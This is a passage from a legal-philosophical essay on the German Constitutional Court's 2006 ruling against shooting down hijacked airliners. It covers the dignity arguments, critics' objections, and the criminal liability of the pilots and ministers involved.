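The union UFO added that the pilot's information comes from the cabin crew, who might be under the attackers' control. It thought the minister would normally have only suspicion to act on.

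The Court found this convincing, partly for a reason that the current, abridged English translation omits. According to HRRS, the judges pointed out that the procedure in Sections 13 to 15 had several stages and many participants, so it would take considerable time. Because an aircraft can cross Germany quickly, there was a danger of hasty decisions. Meeting the Act's strict requirements, which the Bundestag had presented as a safeguard, would use up some of the time available for finding out the facts.

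The uncertainty strengthens the case against shooting, but the dignity argument does not depend on it. The judges raised the uncertain facts as an additional consideration after finding that the state would be treating the passengers as objects. They then called it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in such a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that the killing would remain forbidden even if the minister knew all the facts.

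The ruling on aircraft with only attackers on board supports the same conclusion. The minister could be mistaken about such an aircraft too, yet the Court found that shooting at it would not violate human dignity. Therefore, even if the minister could see perfectly into the cabin and cockpit, which would resolve the pilots' objections, it would still be unlawful to shoot down an airliner full of passengers.

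### Five arguments for shooting

The Court went on to reject five arguments in favour of the clause.

The Court rejected the argument that people who board an aircraft presumably consent to being shot down if it becomes a weapon, calling this a fiction with no realistic basis. The government had argued something close to this when it said that passengers must be aware of the danger they expose themselves to. The Court's view seems right, since knowing that air travel carries a risk is very different from agreeing that the state may kill you.

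A more natural argument is that the passengers are doomed anyway. If they will die within minutes whatever the state does, they lose very little by being shot down, and everyone on the ground may be saved. The Court replied that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. That reply would hold even if the passengers were certain to die, but the Court added that the authorities can rarely be sure of this. The same doubts about what is happening on board affect any prediction of how long the passengers will live and whether a rescue is still possible. In the case of the Corendon flight of October 2026, the police had to assume the worst about an aircraft that then landed on time.

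The government had also argued that the passengers were, against their will, "so to speak, part of the weapon", and that the state was aiming at the weapon and could reach it in no other way. The judges rejected this argument more sharply than any other in the case. In their view, anyone who makes it no longer sees the victims as human beings and treats them as part of a thing, which the object formula forbids.

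Some legal scholars had suggested that individuals may have a duty to give up their lives if that is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether such a duty exists, holding that the question did not arise because the clause was about preventing grave accidents. In the Court's view, even a politically motivated attack of the kind the Act covered would not threaten the existence of the state. The Court therefore gave no answer for an attack that could destroy the state, and did not explain how a minister would recognise one in the few minutes available.

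The strongest argument for allowing the state to shoot down a hijacked airliner was its duty to protect the people on the ground, whose right to life is equal to the passengers'. The Court accepted that in special cases the state may have only one effective way to fulfil this duty, but held that it may use only means the constitution allows. The passengers are also entitled to the state's protection, and if the state shot down the plane, it would deny them that protection and kill them itself.

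According to this answer, the state can generally choose how to fulfil its duty to protect, but it may not choose a means that violates dignity. It seems to follow that a government does not breach its duty to the people on the ground merely by refusing to shoot down an airliner with uninvolved people on board. It must still do everything else it can for them, such as clearing the target area. This answer will satisfy only those who accept that, at least for the state, killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing.

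### Aircraft with no uninvolved persons on board

The Court considered it obvious that shooting at an unmanned aircraft raises no objection on grounds of dignity. Its press release uses the word "pilotless", but the reasoning applies only if nobody is on board. Passengers on an airliner without pilots would be just as trapped as those on a hijacked one, and the same rule should protect them.

The judges held that shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board would not violate the attackers' dignity, because the state respects them as responsible persons when it holds them to the consequences of their own decisions. The attackers can also save themselves at any time by giving up the attack. The passengers of a hijacked airliner did not choose the attack and cannot escape it.

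The Court then applied the proportionality test. It found that saving lives was a sufficiently important aim, that a shot could achieve it in at least some situations, and that no milder measure appeared equally effective. It considered the harm reasonable in relation to the good because the attackers had created the danger themselves, while the people in the target area usually could not avert the attack.

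Doubts about the attackers' intentions did not change this result. The judges reasoned that people who mean no harm can easily show it by turning away or landing when a fighter threatens force or fires a warning shot. A conscious pilot in control of the aircraft can do this, but someone who is alone and unconscious, or who does not know how to fly the aircraft, may be unable to. On the Helios flight described earlier, the man at the controls did not respond to the fighter pilot, although he was trying to save the aircraft.

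The judgment does not make entirely clear how certain the authorities must be that only attackers are on board. In one passage, the Court assumed that there were "no indications" of uninvolved persons. In another, it had in mind situations in which the authorities could reliably establish that everyone on board was an offender. According to HRRS, the German text also requires certainty that the legal conditions are met for a shot to be reasonable, while the current English translation requires only that they are met. The difference could matter for a stolen light aircraft if nobody can see into the back seats, because the authorities would have no sign of a passenger but also no proof that the pilot was alone.

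The people below also have a right to protection. The Court said that the minister had to consider falling wreckage, but left this to be judged case by case. For the clause, it was enough that a shot could sometimes stop the attackers without threatening anyone else's life. The Court did not need to decide whether the minister could fire to save many people in the target if the wreckage might kill a few on the ground. The dignity ruling is therefore clear about innocent passengers but less clear about innocent people on the ground.

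The limits on using military weapons, as the Court understood them in 2006, would have barred the air force from shooting at the lone man in the Frankfurt motor glider in 2003, even though shooting at him would not have violated his dignity.

### What the judges did not decide

The ruling covers only operations outside war, so it does not settle what the armed forces may do if Germany is defending itself against a military attack and civilians are in the line of fire.

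The Federal Constitutional Court also left open how a criminal court should treat a minister who ordered an airliner shot down anyway, or a pilot who fired. It decided only that parliament may not make such killings lawful, so a criminal court might still excuse the people involved.

The judges declared the whole clause void because parliament had lacked the power to pass any part of it. They saw no room for the milder option of declaring it incompatible with the constitution. If dignity had been the only problem, they could have kept the clause in force for aircraft carrying only attackers or no one at all.

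The earlier steps in Sections 14 and 15 remained in force because the complainants had not challenged them separately. German fighters could still force an aircraft off course, force it to land, threaten to shoot and fire warning shots. The Court had just held that the armed forces could not use on-board weapons in disaster relief. Fighters also fire warning shots from those weapons, so the result was slightly odd, and the judges did not address the point.

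## Does the argument from human dignity hold?

The Federal Constitutional Court's case against shooting down an airliner with passengers aboard depends on its claim that the state would be treating them as mere objects. Critics attacked the ruling from the day it appeared. Most of them accept that dignity is inviolable but deny that shooting down the plane violates it. Some writers who support the result think the Court gave the wrong reasons for it.

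### Are the passengers a means?

The object formula goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never simply as a means. The word "simply" allows us to use people as means if we also respect them as ends. A customer uses a baker to get bread, but the baker has agreed to the sale and gains from it, so the customer still respects the baker as a person with purposes of their own. A kidnapper who holds a hostage for ransom shows no such respect. By the Court's reasoning, the state would treat the passengers as the kidnapper treats the hostage, because they would die "as a means to save others".

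Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006) calls this description highly misleading. A means is something a plan needs in order to work, and the minister's plan does not need the passengers. If every seat were empty, the missile would stop the attack just as well, and the minister would be relieved. A kidnapper's plan, by contrast, fails if the hostage escapes, because he has nothing left to bargain with.

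This objection relies on the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moral theologians developed to explain when a person may knowingly cause a harm that would be wrong to intend. The doctrine usually has four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good result, the harm is not the means to that result, and the good is important enough to outweigh the harm. Shooting at an aircraft is not wrong in itself, since the Court had no dignity objection to shooting down an empty one. On this analysis, the minister intends to save the people on the ground and foresees the passengers' deaths without intending them. Those deaths are not the means of saving anyone, and if the aircraft is heading for a full stadium, the good is large.

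Müller reaches the same conclusion through the trolley problem. A runaway tram is about to kill five people who cannot get off the track. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by throwing a heavy man in front of it. Surveys show that most people would divert the tram but would not throw the man, although one person dies and five live either way. According to Müller, this is because the diversion would work just as well if the side track were empty, while the throw works only because the man's body stops the tram. Shooting down the airliner is like the diversion in this respect, since it would work just as well if there were no passengers on board.

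Müller also borrows a point from the legal scholar Kai Möller about what the victims are asking of others. If the heavy man had stayed at home, nobody could have saved the five, so he takes nothing from them by refusing to be thrown. The person on the side track is asking the five to give up a rescue that would have been possible if the track had been clear, and the airline passengers are asking the same of the people on the ground. Their claim is harder to defend than the heavy man's because it deprives other people of something they would otherwise have had.

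Shooting down the airliner still differs from diverting the tram in an important way. Diverting the tram redirects an existing danger, while the fighter pilot creates a new one and aims it at the plane carrying the passengers. Philippa Foot, the philosopher who introduced the tram example in 1967, also discussed a closer case. A stout man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping people inside as the water rises, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they intend to clear the opening and only foresee his death. Foot thought that supporters of double effect would rightly reject this excuse because blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him, though they would find it difficult to say what counts as too close.

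Breaking up an airliner at cruising height with a missile seems almost as close to killing its passengers as blowing up the stout man is to killing him. But the stout man's own body blocks the cave, whereas it is the aircraft that threatens the people on the ground. Philosophers distinguish between using a person and removing a person who is in the way, and neither description quite fits people who are inside the obstacle. The critics are therefore right that the state does not use the passengers, and the Court's phrase is at best imprecise, but they have not shown that the minister can fire without intending to kill.

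### Treating people as objects without using them

The Court's conclusion could hold even if shooting down the plane does not use the passengers as a means. In the same passage, the judges objected that the state would decide unilaterally whether the passengers live, and a person can be treated as a thing without being used. A landlord who demolishes a house with the tenants inside does not use them for anything, but he treats them as part of the building. The airliner more closely resembles a case in which he blows up the house to stop a fire that is about to reach the rest of the street, where it is harder to say whether he treats the tenants as things.

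According to Lepsius, the Court had tied the right to life closely to dignity since its first abortion ruling in 1975, which made it difficult for parliament to limit that right at all. He thinks the judges separated the two in 2006 and returned to the object formula of the 1950s, which concerns how the legal order treats people, not whether they live or die. On his reading, the clause failed because it left the passengers without proper legal protection. He welcomes the change, but suspects that the Court either lacked the courage to announce it or did not notice it.

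Some such separation is necessary, because if every killing violated dignity, no statute could let a police marksman shoot a hostage-taker. But the clause arguably gave the passengers some protection, since it allowed a shot only as a last resort. Lepsius could answer that the clause's conditions made a shot less likely but gave the passengers no say once those conditions were met.

Müller argues for a narrower test. He says the framers of the Basic Law wanted above all to stop the new state from using extreme and humiliating force, such as torture, and that in an older ruling the Court looked for treatment that demeans a person. In his view, a minister who weighs the rights of both groups and then fires does not declare the passengers worthless. Müller also warns that governments will be unable to act in emergencies if courts too freely apply dignity, the one guarantee that nobody can limit.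 Lepsius has some sympathy with this, since he thinks the Court should invoke dignity only as a last resort. But a minister's good intentions cannot settle the matter, because an official who tortures a kidnapper to find a missing child may also have weighed everyone's rights.

Müller's comparison with war is a stronger objection to the dignity argument. If the passengers become objects because they are innocent and cannot escape, the same should be true of civilians killed in a lawful air strike, who are also innocent and, without a warning, have little chance of escape. The Basic Law has no clause that suspends human dignity in wartime. Yet in 1987 the Court accepted that the right to life does not protect civilians from incidental harm when Germany uses weapons against an enemy, because the constitution allows defensive war under the rules of international law.

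The judges avoided this problem in 2006 by ruling only on operations outside war, but that does not explain why the two cases differ. A defender of the ruling might say that a commander can often spare civilians near an arms depot by choosing a different hour or a smaller bomb, but cannot spare people inside the target. However, the law of war also permits some attacks that are almost certain to kill civilians, so this is a difference of degree. Either some lawful acts of war violate dignity, or the objection to shooting down the airliner depends on something more than the passengers' innocence and helplessness, and the Court did not say what that is.

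### Lives that are about to end

Crooked Timber's *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners* (2011) argues that the ruling reduces the Kantian position to absurdity. If the passengers will die within minutes anyway and shooting down the plane would save many people on the ground, it seems perverse to hold fire out of respect for the passengers.

The Court replied that every life has the same protection however long it will last. This answers the claim that a short remaining life is worth less than a long one, but the objection can rest instead on how much each person loses. Suppose the aircraft will hit a tower at 10:15, killing everyone on board. Shooting it down at 10:05 would shorten each passenger's life by ten minutes, while holding fire would shorten the lives of many people in the tower by decades. Someone can believe that all these people have equal worth and still think that those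 in the tower have more to lose.

Müller rejects the Court's view of dignity but defends the Court on this point. He argues that if officials could take remaining lifetime into account, they could also compare the ages of the passengers with those of the people on the ground, and hospitals could discharge the terminally ill to make room for patients with better prospects. These examples are not quite parallel, because elderly passengers and terminally ill patients may have months or years to live. A rule that covered only people facing certain death within minutes, from the attack the state is trying to stop, would not apply to them.

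A better reply is that under the ordinary law of homicide, a nurse who kills a patient an hour before the patient would have died has still committed homicide, and no court would treat the hour as trivial. The wrong of killing someone therefore does not shrink in proportion to the time they had left. Müller also reports the argument that the last minutes may be especially precious, because people can use them to pray or to telephone their families. Both replies show that the state seriously wrongs doomed passengers by killing them, but they do not show that saving hundreds of other people could never justify that wrong.

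The Court also answered on factual grounds that the authorities can rarely be sure the passengers will die. The judges added that people on board may do something that makes the shot unnecessary. On United 93, the passengers' revolt ended the attack before the aircraft reached Washington, though everyone on board died. An earlier revolt, or one against less determined hijackers, might have saved the people on board too.

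This answer leaves room for an exception if the facts are certain, and Müller proposes one. He thinks a statute that lets officials shoot down a plane based on assumptions violates the passengers' right to life, but he would allow them to shoot if a crash were imminent and absolutely certain. However, certainty tends to come too late to act on, as the pilots' association had warned the Court, so the exception might never apply.

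Lepsius goes further and calls the clause a largely symbolic act. He estimates that fighters would need about half an hour to reach an airliner that can cross Germany in an hour, which would hardly ever leave time for a minister's order. He concludes that the clause was not even suitable for its purpose. His argument seems too broad, because fighters need just as long to reach an aircraft that carries only attackers, and the Court found that the clause could work in some of those cases.

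### Counting lives

A utilitarian would compare how many people would die if the state fired and if it did not. Müller notes that this would usually favour firing, because a suicide hijacking typically endangers more people on the ground than on board. Dorf on Law takes the more moderate position that the state may not kill 50 passengers to save 50 other people, but may do so to save some larger number. According to the post, most present-day Kantian philosophers accept that moral prohibitions have limits of this kind.

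The Court accepted no such limit. If each passenger has a right that the state may not take away, that right does not weaken because more people are in danger elsewhere. Beltran de Felipe and Rodriguez de Santiago (2007), in *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, describe this as making dignity absolute, so neither the legislature nor the executive may weigh the lives on board against those on the ground. Before the judgment, Beestermöller (2005), in *Ist im Krieg gegen Terrorismus alles erlaubt?*, had pointed out that the Aviation Security Act departed from an older understanding of basic rights that forbade balancing one life against another.

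Philosophers often defend this refusal to count lives with the example of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Almost everyone agrees that the surgeon may not do it, so saving more lives cannot be enough by itself to justify killing. But the surgeon needs the visitor's body to save the patients, whereas shooting down the airliner would save the people on the ground even if it carried no passengers. The example therefore supports a ban on using people more clearly than it supports a ban on comparing how many would live or die.

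Uncertainty gives a better reason to distrust counting lives. Suppose that 150 people are on board and 1,000 are in the target, and that a shot would stop the aircraft without killing anyone below. Shooting kills 150 people whether or not the attack is real. Holding fire kills nobody if the alarm is false and 1,150 people if it is real. Shooting therefore minimises expected deaths once the probability of a real attack exceeds 150 divided by 1,150, or about 13 per cent. With 10,000 people in the target, the threshold falls to about 1.5 per cent, so a minister who considered only expected deaths would have to shoot down airliners that were very probably harmless.

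Airliners lose radio contact often enough for this to matter, and Lepsius warns that letting officials act on such weak information could cause fatal errors. Those who would decide by comparing the number of lives at stake can avoid this problem by requiring near certainty first, as Müller does. But that requirement then gives the passengers a protection that doesn't follow from comparing numbers of lives.

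But a state that refuses to count lives still favours some people over others. If it never fires, it puts the passengers' remaining minutes ahead of the lives of everyone in the target, however many people that is. Müller treats this as a question about the social contract, asking whether citizens accept some risk that the state will kill them in return for greater safety for all. People who did not know whether they would be on the aircraft or in the target might well choose the rule under which fewer people die, because it would reduce their own risk of dying.

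The Court rejected the idea that real passengers can be presumed to have consented to being shot down, and it is even less clear that an agreement they only would have made binds them. It is also uncertain which rule people would choose. False alarms are routine and suicide hijackings are very rare, so someone who cared only about their own safety might prefer a state that never shoots at airliners, especially if they flew often, as the complainants in the German case did.

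Möller (2010), in *The right to life between absolute and proportional protection*, concludes that the right to life is sometimes absolute or nearly so, but less often than people assume. He finds that the judgment does little to explain what makes a right absolute. This criticism seems fair because the judges asserted that the number of lives saved could not matter, and gave little argument for it beyond the object formula.

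### The people on the ground

Opinio Juris' *Germany Disarms Itself Against September 11 Attacks* (2006), a blog post from the day of the judgment, called the ruling "almost indefensible". Its author had read only a press report and the Court's English summary, but many people probably had the same first reaction. The clause had safeguards, yet the Court would not let the government save people on the ground in this way. Lepsius reports that Otto Schily, then interior minister, and his legal advisers had argued that the state's constitutional duty to protect these people could require it to sacrifice those on board.

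Müller treats the conflict between the duty to respect and the duty to protect as a conflict between the passengers' defensive right and the protective right of the people on the ground. He gives several reasons for ranking the defensive right higher. The Basic Law states the defensive right expressly, while courts and scholars later derived protective rights from that right to strengthen it. The state also interferes with a person's life more directly by killing them than by failing to stop someone else from killing them. American constitutional law goes further and generally recognises no duty of the state to protect people from private violence.

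The state, however, has a duty to protect the people in the tower. Müller points out that the law sometimes punishes people who fail to pull a drowning person out of the water, if they had a duty to do so. Citizens have largely left the use of force to the state in return for its promise to protect them, and the people in the tower depend on that promise because they cannot send up fighters themselves.

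The Court nevertheless let the duty to protect give way in 1977, when it refused to order the government to exchange imprisoned terrorists for Hanns Martin Schleyer, an employers' leader whom the Red Army Faction had kidnapped. His kidnappers killed him soon afterwards. The judges left the government free to choose how to protect life, partly because terrorists could exploit a state whose reactions they could predict. The 2006 judgment cites that decision in support of the state's freedom of choice. A firm rule against shooting down airliners is also predictable, so attackers would know that the passengers will shield them from fighter jets.

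Another reason to put the duty to respect first is that a state can always refrain from killing innocent people, but it cannot always protect everyone. Some writers whom Müller cites suggest that the state would also violate the dignity of the people on the ground if it let them die. If the duty to protect them were absolute too, the government would break the constitution whether or not it shot the plane down. Giving priority to the duty to respect avoids this conflict, though a priority that allowed exceptions in extreme cases would avoid it too.

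In *Hijacked Airplanes* (2007), the criminal law scholar Tatjana Hörnle rejects the ranking for state officials. She argues that a private person who shot at the aircraft would commit a wrong but should be excused by law. Officials, however, act to protect other citizens, so those citizens' right to protection conflicts with the passengers' right not to be killed by the state. She thinks that arguments about rights cannot resolve this conflict, and that the state may therefore save the greater number. Her conclusion follows only if the two rights are equally strong, which the Court denied. Even if they are, it does not follow that the state must decide by numbers, because a state that could not tell which right was stronger might also have reason not to kill.

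Lepsius, by contrast, is glad that the Court gave the duty to protect such a small role, and predicts the duty's "jurisprudential death". This goes too far, because the judges relied on that duty, as owed to people on the ground, to explain why the state may shoot down aircraft carrying only attackers. The duty can justify killing the people who cause the danger, but not others whom the state must also protect.

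This leaves the people on the ground worse off in the rare case where a shot would have come in time and worked. The Court did not deny this, and every version of its argument has this consequence.

### Can the state demand a sacrifice?

The Court left open whether citizens might have to give up their lives to save the state itself. Otto Depenheuer, a German professor of constitutional law, defended such a sacrifice in his 2007 book *Selbstbehauptung des Rechtsstaates* (roughly, "the self-assertion of the constitutional state"). The book drew wide attention after the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, recommended it in an interview with the newspaper Die Zeit.

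A duty of this kind could change how the object formula applies. If passengers owed their lives to the community in an extreme emergency, the state could claim that holding them to this duty treats them, like the attackers, as responsible people. But the passengers chose neither the attack nor the duty, so the claim comes close to the presumed consent that the Court called a fiction.

Those who think the state may sacrifice the passengers can point to military service. A state may conscript its citizens and send them to war knowing that many will die, so demanding their lives cannot always be wrong. Beestermöller (2008), in *Darf der Staat doch Unschuldige opfern?*, finds that this comparison applies narrowly, because a state may conscript only its own citizens. An airliner over Germany will usually carry foreigners, whom Germany could not have called up. A minister who relied on the comparison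 would have to check the passengers' nationalities before giving the order, and one foreign passenger could make shooting the plane down unlawful.

The comparison with conscription is weak even for citizens. Conscripts risk being killed by the enemy, but they have weapons, comrades and some chance of coming home, while the passengers would almost certainly be killed by their own air force. Conscripts are also selected under general rules, whereas the hijackers select the passengers by choosing the flight. The nearest military equivalent would be an order to fire on the army's own soldiers because the enemy was hiding among them, and the power to conscript those soldiers does not obviously include a power to kill them.

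The Court's reservation may matter more for how a government describes an attack than for the passengers' supposed duty. *Book Review*, a reply to Lepsius's commentary, points out that the judges did not define "defence" in Article 87a(2) and concludes that nobody can cite the judgment against a wider meaning. If a later government persuaded the Court that a terrorist attack by air was a matter of defence, the 2006 ruling would not automatically decide the case. The judges would then have to address Müller's question about civilians in war, which they could avoid earlier.

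### Keeping the shot unlawful even if it is right

Some writers defend the result while accepting that shooting could be right. Dorf on Law argues that the constitutional duty to protect gives officials a power to shoot in the most extreme cases, but that parliament should never write this power into a statute. Advance permission would make the killing look normal, and the minister could point to the statute. Without a statute, the minister has to answer to their own conscience and face the consequences. Lepsius similarly reads the judgment as denying parliament the right to make tragic choices in advance.

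Brown (2007), in *Shooting Down Civilian Aircraft*, accepts that shooting down an airliner may sometimes be morally justified, but still wants the law to forbid and punish it. He argues that a society defines itself by what it permits, and that prosecuting the responsible minister would express its regret at having killed its own people. He acknowledges that this would mean punishing people whom others regard as heroes.

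This approach avoids most of the objections above, because it does not depend on whether the passengers are being used as a means or whether enough lives could outweigh theirs. It also explains why the Court could reject the statute without deciding how to judge a particular minister. But it fits the judgment poorly, because the Court held that the shot itself violates the passengers' dignity, and the Basic Law binds ministers to respect dignity as strictly as it binds parliament. A minister therefore cannot have the unwritten constitutional power that Dorf on Law describes.

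The approach also gives up the clause's rules on who could give the order and on what conditions. If a government may be ready to shoot but no statute may provide for it, nobody can debate those conditions in parliament or test them in court beforehand. And the appeal to conscience works only if the minister faces a real risk of punishment. A minister who could count on an acquittal or a pardon would have much the same assurance that the statute was meant to give.

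## What happens to a minister or pilot who shoots without legal authority?

A minister who ordered an airliner with passengers shot down, or a pilot who fired at it, would have killed people unlawfully, but a German criminal court might still not punish them. German criminal law separates whether an act was lawful from whether the person who did it is to blame, and the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled only on lawfulness. On blame, the German text of its judgment, *BVerfG 1 BvR 357/05* (2006), only lists references, starting with two 1949 decisions by the Supreme Court for the British occupation zone on doctors involved in the Nazi murder of psychiatric patients.

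### Justified or only excused

A justified act is lawful, so a police marksman who kills a hostage-taker within the limits of the police laws commits no offence. An excused act remains unlawful, but the court does not punish the person because no one could fairly expect them to act otherwise. The textbook example is a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another man off a plank that can carry only one.

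The difference also affects everyone else involved, because nobody may use force to stop a justified killing, but anyone may defend the victim of an excused one. In lecture notes on excuses, the Freiburg criminal law professor Roland Hefendehl concludes that if shooting down the airliner is only excused, a second pilot could lawfully shoot down the fighter to save the passengers (Hefendehl, in *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 2)*). He answers the objection that this counts against treating the shot as excused by pointing out that lawyers refuse to justify it partly to preserve the passengers' right to be defended.

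### One shot under the Criminal Code

In Ferdinand von Schirach's courtroom play *Terror*, as summarised in Justiz Sachsen's *Terror*, terrorists hijack a Lufthansa Airbus flying from Berlin to Munich with 164 people on board, and it turns towards a football stadium holding 70,000. Major Lars Koch, a Eurofighter pilot, has orders to force the plane off course, but he disobeys and shoots it down. Suppose instead that the defence minister orders the shot, Koch fires, everyone on board dies and the stadium is spared.

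*Terror* (Thommen, 2026), a set of slides that a Zurich law professor prepared for a school, divides the 164 people on board into 155 passengers, four cabin crew, two pilots and three terrorists. Section 32 of the German Criminal Code allows necessary force against an unlawful attack, including an attack on someone else, and Hefendehl thinks it would justify killing the terrorists. A Civil Code rule on dangerous objects would justify destroying the aircraft. But Section 32 permits harm only to attackers, so it does not cover killing the 161 uninvolved people.

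Section 34 covers harm to people who have not attacked anyone. A person may harm one interest to save another from a present danger if there is no other way to avert the danger and the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed. A passer-by may therefore break a car window to free a child from the heat. German lawyers do not allow lives to be weighed against lives under this section, so 70,000 lives do not outweigh 161. FU Berlin's *Lösungsvorschlag Fall 2*, a model answer for law students, applies the rule to an aircraft whose landing would endanger everyone at an airport. The person at the controls steers it into the sea, killing the three passengers on board. Although there are no parachutes and there is no time to clear the airport, Section 34 does not justify the killing, because the lives at the airport do not outweigh even those three.

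A sizeable minority of scholars would justify the shot anyway. Hefendehl reports three of their arguments:

- Volker Erb treats the passengers and the people on the ground as sharing one danger, from which only those on the ground can still escape. If the passengers are certain to die, the law would not be deciding their fate by permitting the shot. It would only be declining to let more people die with them.
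- Klaus Rogall and Walter Gropp rely on defensive necessity, the idea that people may defend themselves against a danger even if the person it comes from has done nothing wrong. Lawyers use it to justify a doctor who kills a child during birth because the mother would otherwise die.
- Torsten Hartleb derives a duty of citizens to give up their lives for the political community from Article 20(4) of the Basic Law, which gives Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order.

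Erb's argument relies on predicting that the passengers cannot be saved, and it makes their legal protection depend on how outsiders rate their chances. The comparison with the birth fails because the passengers neither cause the danger nor increase it by being on board. Hartleb's argument seems the weakest, since the constitution gives citizens the right of resistance in order to limit the state, but he uses it to extend the state's powers over them.

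If the killing is not justified, Koch and the minister need an excuse. Section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a danger to life, limb or liberty, but only if the danger threatens that person, a relative or someone else close to them. It therefore does not cover a pilot or minister who is saving strangers. Koch could invoke it if his daughter were in the stadium, but his defence might still fail because the section denies the excuse to people whose position obliges them to accept a danger.

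### An excuse that is not in the Code

The remaining possibility is the *übergesetzlicher entschuldigender Notstand*, or supra-legal excusing emergency. Parliament never enacted this excuse, but German courts and scholars may develop excuses beyond those in the Criminal Code. It became important after 1945, in the trials of doctors who had cooperated in the murder of patients and said they had done so to save others.

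Hefendehl describes the case of a Dr P., which reached the Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's highest criminal court, in the early 1950s. In 1941 P. took charge of several psychiatric institutions and helped check the lists of patients whom the Reich interior ministry wanted to transfer. He knew that these patients would be sent to the gas chamber at Hadamar. The guidelines allowed him to remove about 5 per cent of the names, but he removed 25 to 30 per cent. He also saved 30 to 40 young people at one institution by falsely describing them as educable, and had about 200 patients brought back from institutions in Hesse. He carried out some of the orders for the remaining transports.

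The court found that P. had knowingly assisted in the murder of the patients he gave up, even though he wanted to prevent the killings. He could not rely on Section 34, because saving some patients did not entitle him to hand over others, or on Section 35, because the patients were neither his relatives nor close to him. The criminal law scholar Kristian Kühl nevertheless concludes that doctors in this position should be excused, because they sacrificed some patients only to save the rest.

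Hefendehl explains this by the purpose of punishment. He argues that someone who averts a greater disaster under pressure similar to that covered by Section 35 does not need to be deterred, and that the public does not need to see them punished. He adds that many people would feel morally obliged to work against a murderous regime as far as they could.

The excuse has limits. In another standard case, a railway official diverts a train from a damaged track to save its many passengers, and kills two workers on the other line. Claus Roxin and Luís Greco, who wrote a leading textbook, would refuse him the excuse because he shifted the danger onto people who had been safe. P.'s patients were all in danger already, as are the passengers of a hijacked airliner, but the people under the flight path are not. If wreckage killed a family in a village that the aircraft would otherwise have passed over,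 the pilot's position regarding those deaths would be much like the railway official's, even if the excuse covered the deaths on board.

The number of lives lost and saved also affects whether the excuse applies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, lawyers discussed whether it could cover a doctor who took a ventilator from one patient to save another. Most rejected this, largely because the doctor would usually be sacrificing one life to save only one other. So the comparison of numbers that Section 34 rules out still matters when a court considers blame. The two positions are largely compatible, because a court can understand why someone killed 161 people to save 70,000 without declaring that the 161 had a weaker right to live.

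On what is probably the prevailing view, Koch would have the excuse. Its supporters say that he acted to preserve life and would have burdened himself with serious moral guilt if he had done nothing. Hefendehl doubts that anyone can usually establish with enough certainty that the passengers are lost, a difficulty the pilots' association also described to the Constitutional Court. He also thinks criminal law is badly suited to such a case, since the threat of punishment will hardly guide a pilot who must choose between killing innocent people and letting many more die.

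### Would the excuse cover the minister?

The minister's case is harder. Under the Criminal Code, a person who induces someone else to commit an intentional unlawful act is liable as an instigator, and courts judge each participant's guilt separately. A court that excused Koch could still convict the minister who gave the order, because an excused act remains unlawful. If the shot were justified, the minister would not have instigated an unlawful act.

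Hefendehl considers it doubtful whether state officials can rely on the supra-legal excuse. The doubt is reasonable, because officials need a legal basis for what they do to citizens, and the Court has said that no statute can supply one here. A minister who could rely on personal conscience would partly escape that rule. But Koch, the pilot, also serves the state, so a strict ban on excuses for officials would expose him to criminal liability too. A court could distinguish the two by the pressure each was under. Koch has minutes to decide and can see the aircraft, while a minister has advisers and may have thought about the decision for years.

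### The dispute over Franz Josef Jung

Franz Josef Jung, Germany's defence minister from 2005 to 2009, said in advance when he would order a shot. On 5 March 2006, less than three weeks after the judgment, the newspaper B.Z. quoted him as saying that he would order one on the basis of the supra-legal emergency if the population were in immediate danger. According to DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007), he told the magazine Focus in September 2007 that he would have a hijacked airliner shot down if nothing else could protect the population. He added that different rules applied if there was a common danger or the democratic order was at risk, and that he wanted the constitution clarified but the coalition could not agree on how.

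The excuse Jung cited as grounds for ordering a shootdown may protect a person from punishment after an unlawful act, but it gives nobody the power to order that act. Hefendehl says expressly that it cannot serve as a legal basis for shooting down airliners. Jung's remark about the democratic order pointed to a different argument, based on questions about defending the state that the Constitutional Court had left open.

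The air force's pilots objected at once. A spokesman for their union said they had the right to disobey illegal orders, and DW's *Pilots of the German air force are threatening to refuse* (2007) reported that they might use it. Jung had also told Focus that he and the air force leadership had decided that only pilots willing to carry out such an order should fly. An officer in an air defence centre told the Leipziger Volkszeitung that the alert crews included only officers fully prepared to obey in a supra-legal emergency, and that a refusal was therefore "not conceivable".

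Green members of the Bundestag collected these statements in a parliamentary question, *Haltung der Bundesregierung zum Abschuss bedrohlicher Flugzeuge* (Ströbele, Wieland and colleagues, 2007). They asked how many pilots had been questioned, what had happened to those who said no, and whether anyone had warned the pilots that they could be prosecuted for manslaughter. The federal government replied that Jung had not instructed anyone to question soldiers and that no other superior had questioned them (Bundesregierung, 2008). It said that soldiers at a fighter wing had confirmed this to the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces. This is hard to reconcile with what Jung and the officer had said. Commanders could have chosen crews without formally asking them, but the government did not suggest that.

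### What a soldier must do with such an order

The Greens also asked whether soldiers would have to obey an order to shoot, or whether Section 11 of the Soldiers Act would allow or require them to refuse. The government answered that the defence minister gives only lawful orders. It confirmed that soldiers must obey lawful orders but would not say whether an order to shoot would be lawful, maintaining that the response to a hijacked aircraft depended on the circumstances of each case.

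Section 11 is fairly clear that a soldier does not commit disobedience by ignoring an order that violates human dignity, and must not carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. The Constitutional Court has held that shooting down an airliner with uninvolved people on board violates their dignity. The pilot may therefore refuse the order, and should refuse it because the killing would have no legal justification. A court might later excuse the pilot from punishment, but the killing would still be unlawful, so the pilot would still have no duty to obey.

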